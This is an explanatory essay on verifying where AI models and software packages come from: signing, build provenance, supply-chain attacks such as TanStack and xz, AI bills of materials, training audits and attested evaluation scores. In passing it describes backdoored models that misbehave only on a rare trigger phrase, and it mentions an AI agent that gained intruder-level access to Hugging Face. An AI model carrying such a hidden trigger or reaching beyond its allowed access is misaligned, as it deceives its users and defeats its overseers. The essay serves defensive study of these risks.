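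NVIDIA's example of a page with this badge is for Llama 3.1, which Meta made. A customer who verifies that model with NVIDIA's certificate learns that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match what Meta released, because NVIDIA's signature would also cover any alteration made before signing. To rule that out, the customer would need a signed manifest from Meta or would have to trust NVIDIA to have checked.

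NVIDIA's instructions also have the customer download the certificate from NGC. Someone who controlled NGC's servers could then offer altered models, signatures from a new key and a matching certificate. A customer who had saved the earlier certificate would notice the change, but a first-time customer wouldn't. NVIDIA is more careful about the checking tool and recommends comparing its digest with a known value before installing it.

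In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). NVIDIA couldn't vouch for the makers of all those models as it does for its own catalogue, so Kaggle's approach is probably the better guide to signing at that scale.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle in which the signature carries the uploader's name instead of the hub's. Users upload models as they always have, and Kaggle signs each one automatically. As the login provider, Kaggle confirms which account the uploader is logged in to. It then gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore for that account, signs the model, stores the signature beside it, checks the signature and displays the result. Access controls determine who may sign for an organisation. OpenSSF sometimes calls this system an integration and sometimes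 a prototype.

OpenSSF says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account, but that is true only if Kaggle has confirmed which account belongs to Meta. An impostor with an account called meta-official would also get an automatic signature and a "signed" status, both correct for that account. The status might even make the impostor look more credible, since users could easily read "signed" as "genuine".

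A user who relies on the displayed status trusts Kaggle at every step, from the login to the final check. Users can also download the model and the signature and verify them on their own computers, which protects against a false status and changes to the stored files. But an intruder who controls Kaggle's login system could still sign an altered Plover as tarn-labs, and every check would pass.

Tarn can limit that risk by signing Plover on its own machines before uploading it, using an identity that doesn't depend on the hub, and telling customers to expect that identity. Sigstore's design allows this, since the training system signs the model as soon as training ends and the hub signs only models that arrive unsigned. If Tarn leaves the signing to Kaggle, it relies on Sigstore's public log for protection. The log records every signature made through Sigstore, so Tarn could find the entry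 if an intruder signed as tarn-labs.

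## How the files were built

A valid signature from Tarn Labs shows that Tarn published a set of files, but Tarn may not know everything that went into them. During the *build*, software collects the source code Tarn's engineers wrote, adds components that other people wrote and packs everything into the installable file that customers download. An attacker who interferes with the build can get Tarn to publish a bad file unknowingly. *Build provenance* is the build system's signed record of which source, builder and settings produced a file.

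Most of the evidence on how well provenance withstands attacks comes from ordinary software, and much of it from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages (bundles of code that developers install by name). GitHub, which owns npm, added provenance to the registry in 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares provenance to an art historian's record of who has owned a painting.

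### Inside a provenance statement

Provenance is usually recorded as an *in-toto statement*. The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for claims about how software was made, which the OMS manifests for models also use. A statement contains the subject's digests and a *predicate*, which holds the facts claimed about the subject. A label gives the predicate's type, so that software can tell provenance from, say, test results.

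The usual predicate for build provenance comes from SLSA, which is short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Suppose Tarn publishes plover-client, a small package that lets other programs send questions to Plover, and builds it on a hosted service. Simplified, its provenance would look like this:

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | plover-client 1.4.0, digest 3e9a |
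| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance |
| Source | Tarn's plover-client repository, commit 71bd |
| Builder | the hosted service's standard machines |
| Settings | the job called "release", run on the main branch |

After checking the signature and the digest, a customer's software should compare the source, builder and job listed in the provenance with the ones it expects from Tarn. This comparison is easy to skip, but the other checks achieve very little without it, because anyone can build a malicious package from their own repository and get valid provenance for it. The comparison exposes a look-alike package because its maker can't get the build service to list Tarn's repository as the source.

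### The build levels

A carelessly run build system can produce worthless provenance, so SLSA's *Build* page defines four grades for build systems.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
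| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge Level 1 provenance with almost no effort. Forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. Forging Level 3 provenance requires exploiting a flaw that most adversaries couldn't exploit.

A build job runs a lot of code that its owner didn't write, including test tools and downloaded components. On an SLSA Level 2 platform, a malicious component may be able to use the job's signing credentials or leave something behind for a later job to pick up. A Level 3 platform has to prevent both, even between two jobs in the same project. According to SLSA, the customer trusts every developer who can influence the build at Level 2, and trusts the platform at Level 3.

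The signature looks the same at either level, so a verifier has to find the builder's name in the provenance and learn from another source which level that builder meets.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). TanStack used *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts uploads from one named automated job and the project needs no long-lived upload token. The malicious uploads came from that job, and the attacker did not edit it or steal an npm password.

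The attack had begun a day earlier, when the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, but one of TanStack's automated jobs ran the proposed code with privileges meant for the project's own code. The proposed code put poisoned files into a cache, a store of components that the jobs shared to save time. When the maintainers later accepted some unrelated changes, the release job started, loaded the poisoned files and ran them. The hostile code then took the job's short-lived login credential and published the packages itself.

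All 84 versions had valid provenance that correctly listed TanStack's repository, TanStack's release job and GitHub's build machines. The check that compares a package with its expected source and builder would also have passed. The separation between a job that handled strangers' code and the job that made releases had failed, and customers cannot see that.

The malware collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. If a victim maintained packages, it added itself to those packages and republished them. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* lists Python packages from two AI companies, Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, among them. These were software libraries, and nobody has reported altered model weights.

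The attack also came close to letting the attackers forge signatures. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had reached two employees' computers and, through them, some internal code repositories containing certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for several operating systems. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them and told Mac users to update by 12 June. It delayed revoking the old Mac certificate until then because revocation would have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine older apps.

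### Did the attacker beat Level 3?

Several security firms, including StepSecurity in the Infosecurity Magazine article and Tenable in *Mini Shai-Hulud*, reported that the packages had Level 3 provenance. By their account, the attacker had defeated the highest build level.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were genuine but the builder met only Level 2, the level that npm's built-in provenance provides. Under Level 3, a build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's signing secrets, or influence the environment of a later build. The attack on TanStack did all three.

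SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but it is right here, because the rules it cites are in the published definition and a shared cache breaks them. The firms seem to have treated the level as a property of the signature. SLSA also claims that a real Level 3 builder would have blocked this attack, which is plausible because the attacker got into the release job through the poisoned cache. It concedes that its framework doesn't cover the unsafe job that ran a stranger's code, and that attackers have other uses for such a job.

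The correction matters less to customers than to SLSA, because customers would have seen the same valid check on the malware whether they had been told "Level 2" or "Level 3". SLSA agrees with StepSecurity's underlying point that provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package but doesn't show that the pipeline ran as its owners intended.

### "Valid provenance, therefore safe to install"

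npm doesn't make this inference. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. To get from "this package has valid provenance" to "this package is safe to install", a customer has to assume several things:

- The provenance is about this exact file, and the named build platform vouched for it.
- The build turned the named source into this file without interference.
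- The people who changed the source were honest and entitled to change it.
- The honest source, with all the components it pulls in, is free of dangerous flaws.

A valid check establishes only the first assumption. The assumption about interference was false for TanStack and for the best-known build attack, the one on SolarWinds in 2020. An implant on SolarWinds' build platform altered a network-monitoring product, which the company then signed, so the update passed when customers checked the signature. Reviewing the source repository wouldn't have revealed the tampering either, because the attackers had not changed the stored source code.

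The assumption of honest source failed in September 2026, when an attacker controlled a maintainer's account for a small npm package called dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. The attacker changed the source and the release settings, and the project's own pipeline built and published the malicious release. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the case. The provenance is still in Sigstore's public log and correctly identifies the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK, a security firm that investigated the release, summarized that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

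Better isolation would not have helped dforge-mcp, because the build followed its instructions. Another package had a similar problem in August, when attackers published ten malicious versions of it, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool that almost every Linux system includes, was slower and more careful. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, became a maintainer and then released two versions with a back door. The signature check passed because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. But the release archive contained a build script that wasn't in the public repository, and that script activated code hidden in the project's test files. A check for provenance from a hosted build of the public repository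 would have revealed that someone had put the archive together by hand. Jia Tan might then have put the script in the repository too, but other people could have read it there.

Even if everyone involved is honest, the source may contain a known vulnerability or depend on a package that attackers control. Provenance can list such a component without indicating that it is dangerous.

### When the provenance is missing

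In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios, a popular library for making web requests, and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, directly from that account, bypassing the project's pipeline. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared npm's public entries for 1.14.1 and the version before it. The earlier version had come from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, while 1.14.1 had come from the maintainer's personal account, which by then had a new email address.

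Software that required every new version to arrive by the same route as the last one would have rejected 1.14.1 immediately. But there's no evidence that the missing provenance entry raised the alarm. Another maintainer was working on the problem 77 minutes after the first malicious upload, and Datadog doesn't report what alerted them. An outside researcher filed public warnings, the attacker deleted two of them using the hijacked maintainer account, and npm removed the packages after about three hours. The missing provenance was good evidence of a takeover, but investigators seem to have used it mostly afterwards.

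The rule would also have missed the other malicious version, which was a 0.x version. The maintainer confirmed that 0.x versions still relied on a long-lived token, so it was normal for them to lack a trusted publisher. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, wrote on the day of the attack that axios had yet to adopt trusted publishing, but the registry entries show that it already had for the 1.x versions. The warning sign Willison pointed to was that neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub.

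Missing provenance is suspicious only if a project normally supplies it. If it doesn't, an attacker will prefer to publish without leaving a record. npm allowed axios releases to be published that way as well as by the safer method.

### Remedies and their limits

Isolated builders directly address the kind of attack used on TanStack. In June 2026 GitHub closed the route through the shared cache by default. Jobs that outsiders can trigger now generally get read-only access to the main branch's cache, according to *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026). The change doesn't meet Level 3, because a malicious build step may still be able to reach the job's credentials. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project has to use a shared build recipe instead of writing its own, and its customers then have to trust whoever controls the recipe. Isolation between jobs would not have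 stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers were on the build platform itself.

Records of code review can help protect against malicious source code. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate Source Track, which sets levels for how a project controls changes to its code. Its attestations record who made a change and whether the project's review rules were in force. A policy requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped the dforge-mcp release, as long as the attacker had only one account. It would not have helped TanStack, whose maintainers never accepted the hostile code into their source. Many open-source projects have only one active maintainer, so nobody can give a second approval, and in the xz case the attacker was one of the people approving changes.

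npm now offers a check on the release as well, called staged publishing. It holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. The hostile code inside TanStack's pipeline couldn't have supplied that approval. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that projects have to opt in, and reports a long argument among developers about whether npm should instead let authors sign their own packages. One reply in that argument was that a compromised build system would happily sign the compromised packages. That is correct if the signing key is on the build system, and much weaker if the author keeps it elsewhere and inspects the package before signing.

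Independent rebuilding removes the need to trust a single pipeline. Other parties build the same source on their own machines and compare the digests. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the compromised ones, and so would a clean rebuild of SolarWinds's product, although only SolarWinds had the source code needed to make one. The method requires the build to be *reproducible*, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same bytes. Many builds are not, because they insert a timestamp or vary in some other harmless way. The rebuilder must also start from source that has not been tampered with. Some Linux distributions built xz themselves from the release archive, which already contained the back door, so their builds contained it too.

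TanStack's release job also gave a simpler warning. The malware broke the project's tests, so both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, and estimates that it could have shortened the exposure by hours. That looks optimistic, since outside researchers spotted the malware within about 20 minutes. The clean-up was still under way nearly five hours after the last upload, so a faster alert would have helped mainly if it had triggered an automatic withdrawal. A more careful attacker would leave the tests working, and TanStack admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if they hadn't broken.

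Customers can refuse any package less than a few days old. This is the crudest remedy for this kind of attack, but it may be the most effective, and it doesn't use provenance. The malicious dforge-mcp version was the latest one for under 36 minutes, TanStack's was found in 20 minutes and axios's lasted three hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided all three. OpenAI was introducing such a rule when the TanStack malware arrived, but the two infected computers didn't have it yet. Waiting depends on somebody else looking at the package in the meantime, and it delays urgent repairs. It also wouldn't have helped with xz, whose first bad version was out for about five weeks, or with SolarWinds, whose customers installed infected updates for months.

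### Training a model as a build

Training fits the SLSA vocabulary fairly well. The source is Tarn's training code, the components are the dataset and Curlew's weights, and the builder is the cluster that ran the job. The resulting provenance would let Tarn's customers reject weights from another job and protect Tarn against an employee who replaced the weights afterwards.

The higher levels are harder to reach. Level 2 needs a hosted platform, and Tarn could meet this requirement by renting a cloud service that signs the provenance. A large lab that trains on its own cluster would be signing the provenance for its own work, so outsiders would have to trust the lab. Isolation is also difficult because a long training run reads from shared storage and restarts from *checkpoints* (saved copies of the partly trained weights). An attacker who can alter a checkpoint is in much the same position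 as the one who poisoned TanStack's cache. SLSA allows outside influence on a Level 3 build only through declared inputs, so the provenance would have to include every checkpoint that the run resumed from.

Independent rebuilding, the strongest of the remedies, mostly doesn't work for AI models. Repeating a large training run costs as much as the original, and few developers would hand over their data. Even a developer repeating its own run may get different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, since the format stores numbers of that size in steps of 8, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers at once in an order that can vary from run to run. The resulting differences in the weights are tiny, but they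 change the digest, and comparing digests can't show whether rounding or sabotage caused the mismatch. Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Researchers have also proposed proofs of training, which aim to check a run without repeating all of it.

Outsiders are also much less likely to notice a bad model quickly. The TanStack malware was a 2.3-megabyte file that anyone could open, and researchers recognised it as malicious. Nobody can find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of weights, and a model that misbehaves only on a rare phrase will pass its ordinary tests. People therefore have to rely more on provenance for models than for software, with fewer other checks to support it.

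Rebuilding is more practical for the small steps after training. Quantising a model takes minutes or hours and needs no secret data. If the tool always produces the same bytes from the same input, anyone with Tarn's original weights can repeat a stranger's conversion and compare the digests. That would show whether a quantised Plover is a faithful copy, which Tarn's manifest alone can't do. The check only works if the stranger records the exact version and settings of the tool.

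## What went into the model

Provenance can tell a customer which system produced Plover's weights, but the customer may also care what Tarn put into them. The base model's licence may forbid commercial use, some of the training data may belong to somebody else, or a dataset may turn out next year to contain planted examples. An AIBOM lets people look these things up. Simplified, Plover's would look like this:

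| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Base model | Curlew 2, digest c41d |
| Training data | Tarn Support Chats, version 3, digest 90fe |
| Training code | Tarn's training script and the packages it uses |
| Training steps | 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, with the settings used |
| Result | Plover's weights, digest 5f1c |

Tarn could write this list in SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, or in CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency published with partners in 13 other countries, lists these as the two widely used formats. Safronov and colleagues, whose TAIBOM design competes with both, say that neither can express what part a dataset played in training. That seems overstated for SPDX, since version 3 has a "trained on" relationship.

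In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, including a digest of the model and the author's signature. A general description covers the model's ancestry, along with its capabilities and limitations. The base model would be much easier to check automatically if it had its own field and digest.

### Unaltered, complete and true

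The customer needs Plover's list to be unaltered since Tarn wrote it, to include everything that went into the model, and to be true in each entry. Tarn's signature establishes only that the list is unaltered. The signature check would still pass if Tarn had also trained on a second dataset without listing it, or had listed version 3 of the support chats but used version 2.

A sceptic can check a false entry by asking Tarn for version 3 and computing its digest, or by asking the people who collected it what it contains. If an entry is missing, they have nothing to start from. CISA wants customers to be able to rule out a newly discovered flaw when the flawed component isn't on the list, but they can do this safely only if the list is complete. CISA also tells authors to say whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. This makes honest lists more useful, but an author who is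 hiding a dataset won't mark it as withheld.

Even honest component lists have large gaps. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) examined 55,444 software bills of materials that six tools generated from 3,287 projects. Agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was as low as 7.84 to 12.77 percent across programming languages. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) points out that, as a result, a supplier whose list lacks a component can plausibly blame the tool. This makes deliberate omissions hard to distinguish from accidental ones.

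For AI models, the gaps begin with what publishers write. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used OWASP's tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every AIBOM had the fields that the format requires, but details specific to AI, such as a model's limitations, were often thin or missing. The study counts a field as complete if it contains anything, so a developer who invented three datasets would score higher than one who left the field blank.

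Some suppliers don't want customers to see the whole list, which makes omissions even harder to find. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) proposes a list with encrypted fields that only some customers can read. If the list's maker removes an entry that a customer wasn't allowed to read, the customer can't tell the deletion from a stricter access policy. *VeriSBOM* (2026) uses mathematical proofs to show that a hidden list satisfies a customer's rules, such as which components are acceptable, but the proofs can cover only the components on the list.

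### Tools that believed what they read

Until recently, much of the software for SBOMs didn't check whether an SBOM had been altered. In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Özkan, Zou and Singelée (2024) tested tools that write SBOMs and tools that read them.

For the tools that write SBOMs, the researchers considered an insider who can edit a project's code but doesn't produce the SBOM. Most of the tools took library versions from the project's own files without checking the libraries themselves. The researchers could make version 1.9 of Poco, a C++ library, appear as version 1.13, which hid a known flaw. They report that this worked for six of the eight programming languages they tried, although their summary table marks one of the six, Python, as safe. The manipulation failed for Java and Rust because their tools download whichever version the project declares, so declaring the repaired version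 would have installed it. In the other cases, the supplier would have unknowingly signed a false list.

The four tools that read SBOMs look up the listed components in databases of known flaws. None of them required a signature or compared a component with the digest on the list. When the researchers edited the version numbers in a finished SBOM and loaded it, the report of known flaws was wrong. Signing the SBOM would not have helped, because the tools would have accepted it after an attacker removed the signature. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, still described signing as uncommon, but based this on an older study.

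Official guidance now addresses part of the problem. CISA's July 2026 update to the 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM adds the author's signature and a digest for each component. The update creates no new requirements, however, and it lists validation among the topics that need further work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

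The component digests may help more than the signature. Özkan and colleagues built a prototype for Python that compares each digest on the list with the one in the public package registry, which would expose an old library listed under a new version number. The same comparison would work for a base model that Tarn downloaded and used unchanged, but not for Tarn's private support chats, because no public registry holds their digest.

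### Letting the training platform write the list

A list is easier to believe if its author watched the training and has no stake in the result. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype at Ghent University in which the training platform is that author. It works as follows:

1. The engineer uploads a dataset, a model to train and the settings.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container. The engineer can't run any code of their own there.
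3. The platform computes digests of everything that went in and came out, and records the software environment.
4. It writes the AIBOM in CycloneDX, adds an in-toto attestation of the run, and signs both with its own key.

Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average on one consumer graphics card, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These models were small, and larger files take longer to hash, so producing the record would take much longer for a large language model. It would probably still take a small fraction of the training time.

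The platform's designers also analyzed how someone might attack it. Digests and signatures expose any change to the files after training unless an attacker steals the platform's private key, and the prototype uses a single key for everything. An attacker who breaks out of the container could interfere with training. A stolen login would also give an attacker access, and the platform doesn't yet raise alerts about suspicious activity. A correctly formatted dataset that contains poisoned examples passes every check because the platform doesn't judge data quality. Outside attackers have not yet tested the system.

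An auditor needs only the signed record, the platform's public key and any files they want to check against the record. But they must trust the platform's operator completely, and the authors suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Developers would find the platform very restrictive. The prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images, so Tarn couldn't train Plover on it. The authors don't intend the prototype for production use.

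Under TAIBOM, by contrast, Tarn can train Plover however it likes. Whoever supplies a dataset signs a statement containing its digest, Tarn signs statements about its training code, and a further signed statement links both to Plover's weights and settings. The links extend to the software that runs the finished model. If someone later finds a flaw in a library that Tarn used for training, customers can follow the links to every affected model.

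Nobody independent watched the training, so the link between the data and the weights depends on Tarn's word. An auditor has to trust each signer in the chain, including the one with the most reason to hide something. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their design doesn't mean secure. They leave for later how to withdraw a statement about a component that turns out to be bad. For datasets of many petabytes, they suggest signing only samples, which would miss changes elsewhere in the data. They report no cost measurements.

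### Checking the training itself

Tarn may not want to train on someone else's platform, and its customers may not want to take its word. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence a developer could produce from its own training run.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using the training run's history. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the previous weights and a randomly chosen batch of examples. If a developer saves regular checkpoints and records which examples it used, an auditor can test this log by restoring one checkpoint, repeating the steps up to the next and comparing the results. The proposal relied on the observation that faking such a log for a stolen model would take as much computation as training the model honestly.

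That observation turned out to be false. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) cites a counterexample from other researchers and describes further weaknesses. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to false proofs that take little compute as an open problem.

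One weakness was that repeated training rarely gives identical weights, because of the rounding differences that also prevent independent rebuilding. Auditors therefore had to accept close matches, which made cheating possible. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lets auditors require exact matches by making the hardware calculate repeatably. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. The method slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, and the auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the trainer.

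The audit is for a client who pays someone else to fine-tune a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

1. The client and the provider agree on the base model, the data and the settings, and record their digests.
2. The provider trains, recording a digest for every step and saving a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. The provider seals the records, so that it can't change any of them later.
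4. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random. For each one, the auditor restores the checkpoint before it, replays the training up to that step and rejects the run if anything differs.

If k of the N steps are bad and the auditor picks s steps to check, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and 10 picks, the chance is 5 percent for one bad step, 23 percent for five and 41 percent for ten. The actual chance can be somewhat higher because replaying from a checkpoint also checks the steps in between.

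With five bad steps, an auditor picking steps at random needs 74 picks for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. Focusing on steps whose reported measurements look odd can reduce that number. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at five steps, 19 picks were enough. When it had skipped the adjustment at five steps, two of the three test runs needed 92 picks, more than random picking requires. The provider writes the measurements itself, so a careful cheat could make them look ordinary.

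In a complete test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers planted two false reports and one skipped adjustment in a run of 100 steps. The random audit stopped at a step where the reported adjustment was zero but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so auditing such a short run adds considerable time.

All this requires the developer to show an auditor its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a computation was correct without revealing the secret inputs, but proving every step of training is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes per step on an image model with 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of a small language model.

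Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then picks some test text, and the developer proves what score the committed weights get on it. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

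The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", which is misleading because Tarn could produce exactly the same proof if it had stolen Plover's weights the day before. The paper itself says that a certificate of this kind doesn't guarantee provenance.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves the steps of fine-tuning. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove and under four seconds to check. Commitments add another 156 to 554 seconds. For the smallest model, 1,000 steps would take between about a day and a half and a little over three days, depending on how much of the commitment work the developer could reuse. Each step in these tests used a single training example, while real fine-tuning usually processes many per step.

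| Method | What the auditor must see | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints and the examples used between them | That nobody can fake the log cheaply, which is untrue |
| ReplayAudit | The base model, checkpoints and examples for the chosen steps | The steps nobody replayed, and that the agreed data is harmless |
| zkLLMPoT | The proof and the auditor's own test text | Everything the developer says about the training |
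| VeriLoRA | Commitments and proofs | That the hidden base model and data are the ones the developer names |

ReplayAudit and VeriLoRA apply only to fine-tuning, so even a perfect result from either would leave the base model's own training unexamined.

### A base model that nobody listed

Suppose Tarn actually built Plover on Kestrel, whose licence forbids this, but signed a bill of materials that lists only Curlew. On a platform like AIBoMGen, Tarn would have had to upload Kestrel, and the record would contain a digest that anyone could match with Kestrel's published files. But if Tarn had altered Kestrel even slightly before uploading it, the digest would not match those files. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking records into a full ancestry for future work.

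ReplayAudit wouldn't necessarily help either. Its tests showed that a provider can swap the base model undetected if the step records leave out the digest of the agreed specification. Including the digest protects a client from its provider, but Tarn is both, so it can specify Kestrel in the audit and still leave it off the published list. VeriLoRA keeps the base model secret by design, so an auditor would need some way to connect the commitment to a known model.

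In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They presented it as their own work, built on Meta's Llama 3. Other developers soon noticed that its code closely matched that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released earlier that month. Critics reported that Llama3-V's weights behaved like MiniCPM's with random noise added. Both models could also read characters on ancient bamboo strips, and they made the same mistakes. MiniCPM's developers had collected and labelled the images of those strips but had never published them. The two students apologised and the team withdrew the model.

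MiniCPM was built on Llama 3, so a signed bill of materials that named Llama 3 as Llama3-V's base model would have looked reasonable even though it omitted MiniCPM.

Comparing weights is the stronger test when both sets are available. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains closely correlated with its base, whereas models trained from separate random starting points are almost uncorrelated, weight for weight. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.0002. Adding random noise a tenth as large as the weights to a copy would lower its correlation with the original only from 1 to about 0.995. A high correlation is very hard to explain by coincidence, but it doesn't show which model came first or whether the developer had permission. A low correlation doesn't prove independence, because long further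 training weakens the resemblance and a model trained on another model's answers can copy much of its behaviour without sharing its weights.

Comparing behaviour only requires being able to question both models, so it works even when their weights are secret. Similar answers to common questions are weak evidence of copying because many models learn from the same public text. Shared mistakes on obscure material are much stronger evidence. The bamboo strips also suggested which model was the copy, since only MiniCPM's developers had that data. But behaviour alone can't always distinguish a copy of the weights from a model trained on the other's answers.

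These comparisons can disprove a bill of materials, but they can't confirm that it is complete. An auditor who suspects that Kestrel is an ancestor of Plover can test the two against each other. To rule out every hidden ancestor, the auditor would need to test Plover against every model that Tarn could have used, including unpublished ones.

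## Evaluation results vouched for by a platform or secure hardware

Even a complete and truthful bill of materials wouldn't show a customer how well Plover works. Its model card lists a score of 81.2, but Tarn entered and signed that score itself. To trust the score without relying on Tarn's word, the customer needs evidence from something Tarn doesn't control, such as the platform that hosts the model or the chip that ran the test.

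### Hugging Face's badges

Hugging Face lets publishers put scores in a small structured file beside the model. The site shows them on the model's page and copies them to a public leaderboard for that test. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation, the required entries are the test's dataset, the task and the score. A publisher can therefore get a score onto a leaderboard by typing a few lines, without anyone having checked it.

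Badges next to the scores give readers some idea of where they came from.

| Badge | When it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| community | Somebody has proposed the score and the model's owner hasn't accepted it yet | Who ran the test, and whether they ran it properly |
| source | The file contains a link to test logs or another source | Whether the source supports the score |
| verified | A valid token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own service | Which weights and settings the test used |

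Anyone can propose a score for anyone's model, so a "community" score might come from a careful tester, a competitor or a fan. The "community" badge disappears once Tarn accepts the proposal. A score needs only a link to get the "source" badge. The link might lead to a full set of answers that a reader could grade again, or to a Tarn brochure that repeats the number.

The "verified" badge is much stronger. It means that the test ran on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's computer rental service, using Inspect AI, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Tarn can't get this badge by typing in a number. The trust root is Hugging Face, which runs the machines and decides whether the token is valid. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with the kind of access that the AI agent gained in July, might be able to produce a false token.

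Customers of Hugging Face Jobs can run their own programs there, so the token proves little unless the company makes sure nobody has modified the test. The documentation doesn't explain how it does this. The score file also has an optional entry for the version of the test but none for the digest of the weights. Unless the token contains that digest, Tarn could replace Plover's weights and leave the old score in place. Hugging Face describes the feature as a work in progress, so it may still close these gaps.

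### How a chip vouches for a test

A developer that keeps its weights secret may not want to upload them to Hugging Face. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should let the developer prove a result without anyone having to trust the machine's operator. The steps below follow *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), except for the last, which comes from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). In this example, an outside auditor has written the test.

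1. The chip's maker burns secret numbers into the chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a digest of each layer of software before that layer runs, from the firmware up to the test program. Engineers call these digests *measurements*.
3. The software in the TEE creates a temporary key pair, and the auditor sends it a random number that nobody has used before.
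4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the temporary public key and the random number. The number shows that the report is new.
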